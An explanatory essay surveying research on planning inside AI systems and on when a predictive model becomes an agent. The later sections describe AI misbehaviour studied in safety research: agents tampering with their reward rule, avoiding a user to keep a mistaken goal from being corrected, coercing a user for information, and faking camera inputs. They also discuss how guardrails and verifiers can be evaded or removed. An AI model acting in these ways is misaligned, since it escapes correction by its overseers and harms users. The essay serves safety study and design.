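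Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual parts of the network. Its three layers each hold 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 *channels*, and 59 of these record parts of a route. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, a box there will go right. Erasing the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in only 37 of the route channels, chosen at random, still lowered the share by 41%.

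The network builds a route in four steps:

1. Boxes and targets activate the channels on the squares around them.
2. Learned weights copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, or into a channel for another direction if the route has to turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route and so erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

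The weights in the second step encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. This is part of the transition function, and the network learned it through model-free training. The network also represents competing routes at the same time and selects one. When the team cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both routes remained active. This process is closer to the definition of search than the first study had suggested.

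The agent evaluates something narrower than the total reward, however. Each step reduces the reward, so shorter routes are better, but the activity along a route doesn't encode its length. The agent picks shorter routes because it finishes constructing them sooner. If routes grow by one square per tick from each end, a route of four pushes joins up after two ticks and a route of eight after four, by which time the agent has settled on the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. That they could improve the agent this way is good evidence that they understood it correctly.

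The agent's designers helped it by giving it a network that has a place for every square and updates each place largely from its neighbours. This suits Sokoban, where changes to a square also depend largely on the squares next to it. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* suggests that this layout led the agent to learn an implicit model. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small maze game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

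### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines, and it was not designed for research on planning. It normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network alone picks a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

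"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela's network looks ahead, using 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, what it stores about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The experiment changes the board slightly so that the best move is different, then copies the activations for one square from the altered board into the network's calculation for the original one.

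In the tenth of 15 layers, replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the right first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. For the most influential of the remaining squares, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. One component often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

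The puzzles all came from positions where look-ahead was likely, so they don't show how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on it. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play, so they claim look-ahead but not search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, because the network's learned preferences can override it.

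Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training is a form of amortised planning. In doing so, it seems to have also learned to do some of the looking ahead itself. Because the network was trained on search results, it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban work that planning can arise from reward alone.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

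A language model outputs one token at a time, but it may select a later word in advance. If the first line of a couplet ends in "day", the model could select "away" at the line break and write a second line that leads up to it. It could also write the second line without a planned ending and select a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. In their strongest test, as *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes it, they suppressed the activity that represented the planned word and added activity for a different one. This changed the line's ending only when they intervened at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

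Results from other models are less consistent. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as an active planning site only if an edit there redirects the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that edits at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model it tested, while edits at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Success at the last word may not be evidence of planning, because an edit there may simply change the sound the model later has to match, and a model that improvises also has to retain that sound.

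If the model composes towards the new rhyme, the words in between should change to suit it. *What's the plan?* finds that they do to some extent. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds little sign of it. Edits changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words leading up to it made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, which tested open models, edits throughout the line did not redirect the rhyme at all. The added word appeared in 1,545 lines, and in 1,540 of them it was the first word of the line. But that method starts from activity that makes a model write a particular word immediately, so it could miss a plan stored in another form.

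Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for similar planning sites in small models writing text about cooking and writing code, and found no suitable features. Its explanation is that poems and nursery rhymes are common enough online for models to form distinct features for rhyme sounds. Models may plan code in ways that this method can't detect.

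So some models represent a future word, and editing that representation changes what they write. None of these tests shows a model comparing candidate rhymes by how each would affect the line. Writing a couplet is also much simpler than playing Sokoban, because no environment responds to each word.

### Stacking blocks under false names

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly judge planning in language models by whether the plans work. PlanBench, a widely used set of tests, includes Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Hao and colleagues used to test RAP. In this puzzle, the model can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top.

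A model's training data may include thousands of descriptions of stacked blocks, so PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". Other versions use real words with misleading meanings. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) explains that the disguise is meant to test how far models depend on common sense about the things the words describe.

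Early language models planned badly, and language models still have that reputation even though some newer ones do well. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) says that standard models reliably fail beyond a few blocks, but it cites work from 2023 and 2024. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of problems across four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, without any special help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but with a system built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, it solved every problem in three of the tasks and more than 90% in the other.

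PlanBench has become too easy for the best models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, more than Scorpion Maidu, a strong conventional planning program. When names were disguised, Gemini solved 231 problems across all the problem types, nearly as many as Scorpion Maidu. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with disguised names.

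The disguise therefore shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro relies far less on familiar words than GPT-4.1 did. It doesn't show that Gemini searches, because Blocksworld can always be solved with a simple recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With five blocks, this takes at most 16 actions, eight to unstack and eight to rebuild, and never requires comparing possible futures. A model that recognises the puzzle behind the false names can apply the recipe. The tested models did especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, where such recipes are likely to exist. Requiring shorter plans, or using problems in which an early mistake can't be undone, would test search better.

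### Writing the plan down

Models that reason in text before they answer can also write out a predicted state, read it back and continue from there. It is hard to tell how a commercial model learned to do this, because few people know what was in its training data. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a language model from scratch on an invented world.

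The world consists of recipes for combining items. For example, Crystalgrain and Glowfern make a Quartz Solution, which may be an ingredient of something else. The model receives a set of items, some of them useless, and has to make a target item within 20 steps. One version learned to output the next action directly. The other first wrote out how the target breaks down into ingredients and what each combination produces before acting. The table shows average success on new combinations of items.

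| Steps needed | Gain from writing out the transitions |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 9 points (from 90% to 99%) |
| 6–8 | 39 points |
| 9–20 | 46 points |

The version that acted directly learned faster at first and used fewer tokens, but its performance levelled off at a lower level. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the written examples also demonstrated a systematic way to break the task down and gave the model more computation per action. The model received no planning program, but it was trained on text that demonstrated what a planner does.

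Knowing the individual steps was not enough to solve longer tasks. A model trained only on tasks of up to five steps solved 93% of those within eight attempts, but only 0.8% of middle-length tasks (six to eight steps) and none of the longer ones. Adding 5% of the available middle-length tasks to the training raised success on that length to 52%. A model trained on all the short and middle-length tasks solved 2.7% of the long ones, and adding 5% of the long tasks raised this to 11.5%. But with the same addition, average success on middle-length tasks fell from 88% to 42%, so a little practice on long tasks is less clearly beneficial than Men and colleagues' summary suggests.

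When the training data contained two examples with poor decisions for every good one, success on medium-length and long tasks dropped to nearly zero, and extra attempts didn't help. Later reinforcement learning could improve planning only when the model had learned enough to build on but had not yet mastered the task.

Writing out each state could work well for recipes and blocks, since an inventory of nine items fits into a line of text. It could still be a slow or unreliable way to plan in the physical world, even for a model that has learned the method perfectly, because a description of a cluttered kitchen would have to be longer or leave out details that may matter.

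### Games with unknown rules

Blocksworld prompts include the rules, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an agent has to find out by acting what its actions do and what its goal is. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% at the release. In September 2026, the Foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games.

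Memorisation is unlikely to explain success in unfamiliar games, so the rise is good evidence that models have become better at working out how a new environment behaves and acting on it. It doesn't show how they do this. A model could infer the rules and compare sequences of moves, try actions until something works and keep careful notes, or recognise a resemblance to games it has seen. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The weights were the same, so the 37-point difference came from the software around the network.

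Researchers could test for planning here much as they did in Sokoban. Where a model writes out its predictions, they could change one predicted state in the text and see whether the next move follows the altered prediction. If the move stayed the same, the model would not be acting on the written plan, and they would have to look for the plan in its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in a network with 1.29 million parameters and a place for every square of the board, but a frontier model is vastly larger and has no such layout.

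## When does a predictive model become an agent?

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the network. Such software can also determine whether a model acts at all. Suppose a delivery company has a model of weather and traffic that predicts journey times, in minutes, for two roads:

| Weather | Probability | Coast road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 30 | 45 |
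| Rain | 0.3 | 80 | 50 |

A dispatcher who queries the model gets a forecast that the coast road will take 45 minutes on average and the inland road 46.5. A programmer then writes a short loop that queries the model about both roads every morning, picks the one with the lower average and sends a driverless van down it. The model and its forecasts haven't changed, but the model is now part of an agent.

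The loop added a goal, a rule for selecting actions and a channel for carrying out the selected action. The forecasts alone don't determine the choice, which also depends on the goal. To minimise its average travel time, the van should take the coast road. If it has to arrive within an hour, it should go inland, because the coast road takes too long whenever it rains. The channel can be a person, such as the dispatcher, if the loop only prints a recommendation and she always follows it.

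LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI design, divides agency in a similar way, into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. A system can have more or less of each. The van's loop has very limited affordances, since it can only choose between two roads.

### Three accounts of agency

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chances of getting it are:

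going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left. It also changes direction if they alter the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't adapt like this, because it stays the same size when someone widens the pipe.

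The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice. So the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Another approach looks for agency inside the system. The conjecture behind the *agent structure problem* is that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one, such as a world model and a search over plans. According to *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and it became popular when John Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on his own version, set out in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* defines agent-like behaviour as changing how events would have gone by default. The behaviour is more agent-like when its target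 is more specific.

The conjecture can only be probabilistic, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same behaviour. Such a table would be far too large to build for most environments, so a compact system that handles many situations seems likely to contain something like a map and a search procedure. But nobody has yet made this precise. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* leaves open what a planning module would look like, how it relates to search, and what a heuristic is. The Sokoban network that builds and compares routes is one example that supports the conjecture. GC-IDM, which reached its goals without running a predictor, shows that the conjecture needs some condition on how varied the tasks are.

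*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that an observer can't check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. For example, an observer could draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick. The observer must also choose what counts as a goal, because one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, and one can explain any behaviour with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The paper calls the full set of choices a *reference frame*. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal definition of frames to later work.

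### Three borderline cases

Here is how the three accounts apply to a thermostat, a fixed table that lists a road for each weather report, and a language model that can call software tools in a loop.

| | Would it adapt to new effects of its actions? | Does it contain a model and a search? | Which choice of frame matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Whether the system includes its designers |
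| Lookup table | No | No | Whether different outputs for different inputs count as adapting |
| Language model with tools | Only an experiment can tell | Mostly unknown | Whether the system includes the tools and the prompt |

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained reinforcement learning policies the same way, because a frozen policy usually won't adapt to such a change, but the training process that produced it would have. This is an odd result for anyone who calls DreamerV3 an agent while it plays, but it traces much of the goal-directedness to the design or training process.

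A language model's weights are usually frozen too, but its choices also depend on its prompt. Suppose the command "archive" now deletes files, and the prompt describes this change. If the model switches to another command that keeps the files, it has adapted. Because a language model may react to any change of wording, the experiment needs a control in which the prompt also states that none of the commands will have any effect. If the model's choices still vary with the description of "archive" in the control, it is reacting to something other than the consequences of its commands.

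Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and their method wrongly counts a person and a robot with the same goal as a single agent. They also accept that the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes, and to that extent they agree with Abel and colleagues. Agency still isn't a matter of taste, because once someone has decided whether "the thermostat" includes its designers, whether it would adapt has a definite answer.

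### Why the location of the goal matters

The van's loop keeps its goal in a separate line of code, where anyone can read it. In other agents, the goal exists only as a stream of rewards, which the agent may be able to influence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward.

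Suppose the delivery agent earns 1 point per parcel, and the program that awards the points runs on a computer it can reach. It considers two plans:

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Points received | Points under the present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all day | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change the rule to 100 points per parcel, then deliver | 45 | 4,500 | 45 |

An agent that maximises the points it receives will change the rule. Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should use its present reward function to score the futures it predicts. With R_t for the reward function in force at step t, and k for the present step, the two objectives are:

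received reward: maximise Σ R_t(s_t), summing over future steps t

present reward function: maximise Σ R_k(s_t), summing over the same steps

Under the second formula, changing the rule only wastes time. To use this formula, the agent needs predicted states and access to the reward function itself. A model-free learner that receives only a numerical reward has neither, and if it ever happens to carry out the second plan, the 4,500 points reinforce whatever it did. A world model alone is not enough either. DreamerV3 learns to predict rewards from the ones it has received, so after one successful change of the rule, its model would learn to predict high rewards for tampering.

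Scoring by the current reward function causes trouble when that function is wrong and people want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, but the initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two switches that set the reward for each kind of object to +1 or −1.

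| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises received reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present function, and takes into account that a new function would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses the present function, and plans as if that function will guide all its later choices | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |

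The agent in the middle row protects its mistaken goal, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks. The agent in the last row ignores this effect, so it has no reason to resist or seek correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between these two designs based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. In another design, the agent treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. This agent has an incentive to be corrected, but its incentive to get information may be so strong that it interrogates the user by force.

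These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other companies could read the reward function, the agent might change it to look like a more cooperative partner. An agent that never tampers with its reward function can still do harm by pursuing a badly written one.

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. V-JEPA 2's planner could be open to this because it compares the predicted encoding of the camera image with the encoding of a goal image. Everitt and colleagues discuss scoring the agent's belief about the state instead, since an agent that has taped up a picture knows that no diamond is there. The reward function must then match the way the belief is encoded. If (0.9, 0.1) means that a parcel has been delivered,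 but further training changes it to mean that the parcel is missing, the same function will reward the opposite of what it should.

Moving the evaluation into a model can also leave an incentive in place unnoticed. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from a user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers would probably train the click model on past users, whose opinions had shifted in response to recommendations. The predicted clicks would then include the effect of those shifts, and the recommender would still adapt to how it can change users' opinions.

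### Building a predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding these incentives by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goal. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

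Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify the predictor in more detail. Its training has two unusual features:

- **Contextualisation.** The training data separate facts from claims. If a driver posts that the coast road is clear, the recorded fact is that the driver posted this. Whether the road is clear becomes a separate question, to which the predictor assigns a probability. It therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
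- **Consequence invariance.** Training never favours a predictor because of what happened after someone used its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions by how well their published forecasts turned out.

A program around the predictor decides what to release. Suppose the chance of some harm is 1% if the system withholds an answer and 5% if it gives the answer. Giving the answer raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, which increases the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.65. If the limit on that increase is 1, the system withholds the answer.

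The guardrail is only as good as the predictor, which might itself underestimate harm. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with the same training loss, with each predictor weighted by its probability at random initialisation. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

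The inequality is close to common sense. If dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't single them out, training will rarely produce one. It is harder to show that both numbers, the share of predictors that are dangerous and the degree to which training favors them, are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, without measuring either. They consider harms that would require a predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plan had to pass 20 checks, and a faulty predictor had an independent 10% chance of missing the danger at each, the chance of missing it at all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a network's errors are rarely independent, and a single underlying error could cause all 20 misses.

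The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation has to achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. The 2026 result is therefore a conditional argument for a design, and it doesn't yet show how well a trained system would predict.

### Checking plans against a separate model

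Another proposal is to add an independent check to the agents that people will build anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification.

For the van, the specification might be that the chance of driving into floodwater stays below 1 in 10,000 per trip. The world model predicts which roads will flood, and the verifier calculates an upper limit on the risk of the proposed route. The van sets off only if this limit is below 1 in 10,000. The world model should include every effect that matters for the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution, for example by treating a road as flooded unless it can rule this out. The van would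 then sometimes stay in the depot when the trip would have been safe.

The guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is right. If the model includes rain but not burst water mains, a route flooded by a burst main can pass the check. Keeping the model separate from the agent helps, because the agent's errors then don't automatically carry over into the check. But an agent that submits many plans can find the verifier's mistakes, just as planners find errors in their own models.

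Work from 2026 develops the idea but doesn't remove this dependence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such abstractions, so the verifier could allow for it. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) covers 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, the execution of actions, or later updates. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the two proposals. Before an agent installed a software patch, for instance, a Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further protection.

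### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can influence the world without a loop if people read its forecasts. Suppose the coast road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam when nobody sees a forecast. If the forecaster publishes a probability f, some drivers stay away, and the chance falls to 0.9 − 0.8f. Publishing 90% makes the true chance 18%, and only a forecast of 50% matches the chance that results from publishing it.

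When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one answer can be correct. Suppose drivers rush to fill their tanks whenever the published chance of a petrol shortage is above 50%, and a shortage then follows 99% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. Forecasts of 99% and 30% would both be correct once published, but the outcome is more predictable after the 99% forecast, which has an average squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the 30% forecast. A training process that rewarded accuracy after publication would therefore favour publishing 99% and causing the shortage, even though nobody had given the forecaster any goal except accuracy.

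Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this, since the error measured after publication is never used in training. The predictor instead estimates how likely a shortage is if we publish a forecast of 30%. It treats the published forecast as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues recommend for a model's own actions. When several forecasts would come true, the surrounding program chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. This seems reasonable, but it gives the program a small amount of agency, because the program selects an output for its consequences.

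As another remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 asking what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no effect on the world. For the coast road, the answer is 90%. That is correct for the imaginary world but would badly mislead drivers who took it as a forecast for their own morning.

### Simulated agents and missing loops

A good traffic model has to predict drivers, who have goals of their own. Predicting a goal is different from having it, but a system that carries out the predicted actions can end up pursuing the goal. For example, a model might estimate an 80% chance that a burglar will try the side door, which is only a prediction about burglars. But if a program repeatedly queries the model for the burglar's most likely next action and carries it out, the program will commit a burglary.

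Language models trained to continue human text are closer to this loop than to the question, because they produce what a person might have written, even a person who is lying. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people also makes it sensitive to the consequences of what it writes. Contextualisation and consequence invariance address these two causes, respectively.

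Training could still produce a network that pursues a goal internally. The Sokoban agent learned to build and compare routes without being designed to, but its training rewarded outcomes, which the Scientist AI's training rules out. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner in the predictor would either show up in the explanations it has to give or make coordinated errors that raise its training loss. They acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in language, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

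The third objection is that users can add whatever the designers left out. The actor-critic design, which is standard in reinforcement learning and used in DreamerV3, is an example. In the simplified version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic only tries to predict reward accurately, and the actor only picks the action with the highest prediction. Together they try to influence the reward, although someone who examined the critic alone would conclude that it does not.

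Bengio and colleagues' guarantee concerns goals that arise inside the predictor, and they state that it doesn't rule out using the predictor in an agent. They want any such agent to run in code that people can audit, with the guardrail checking its actions. But someone with their own copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail and write a loop as short as the one that sends out the van. Preventing that would require controlling who has access to the predictor and what their software can do with its answers.
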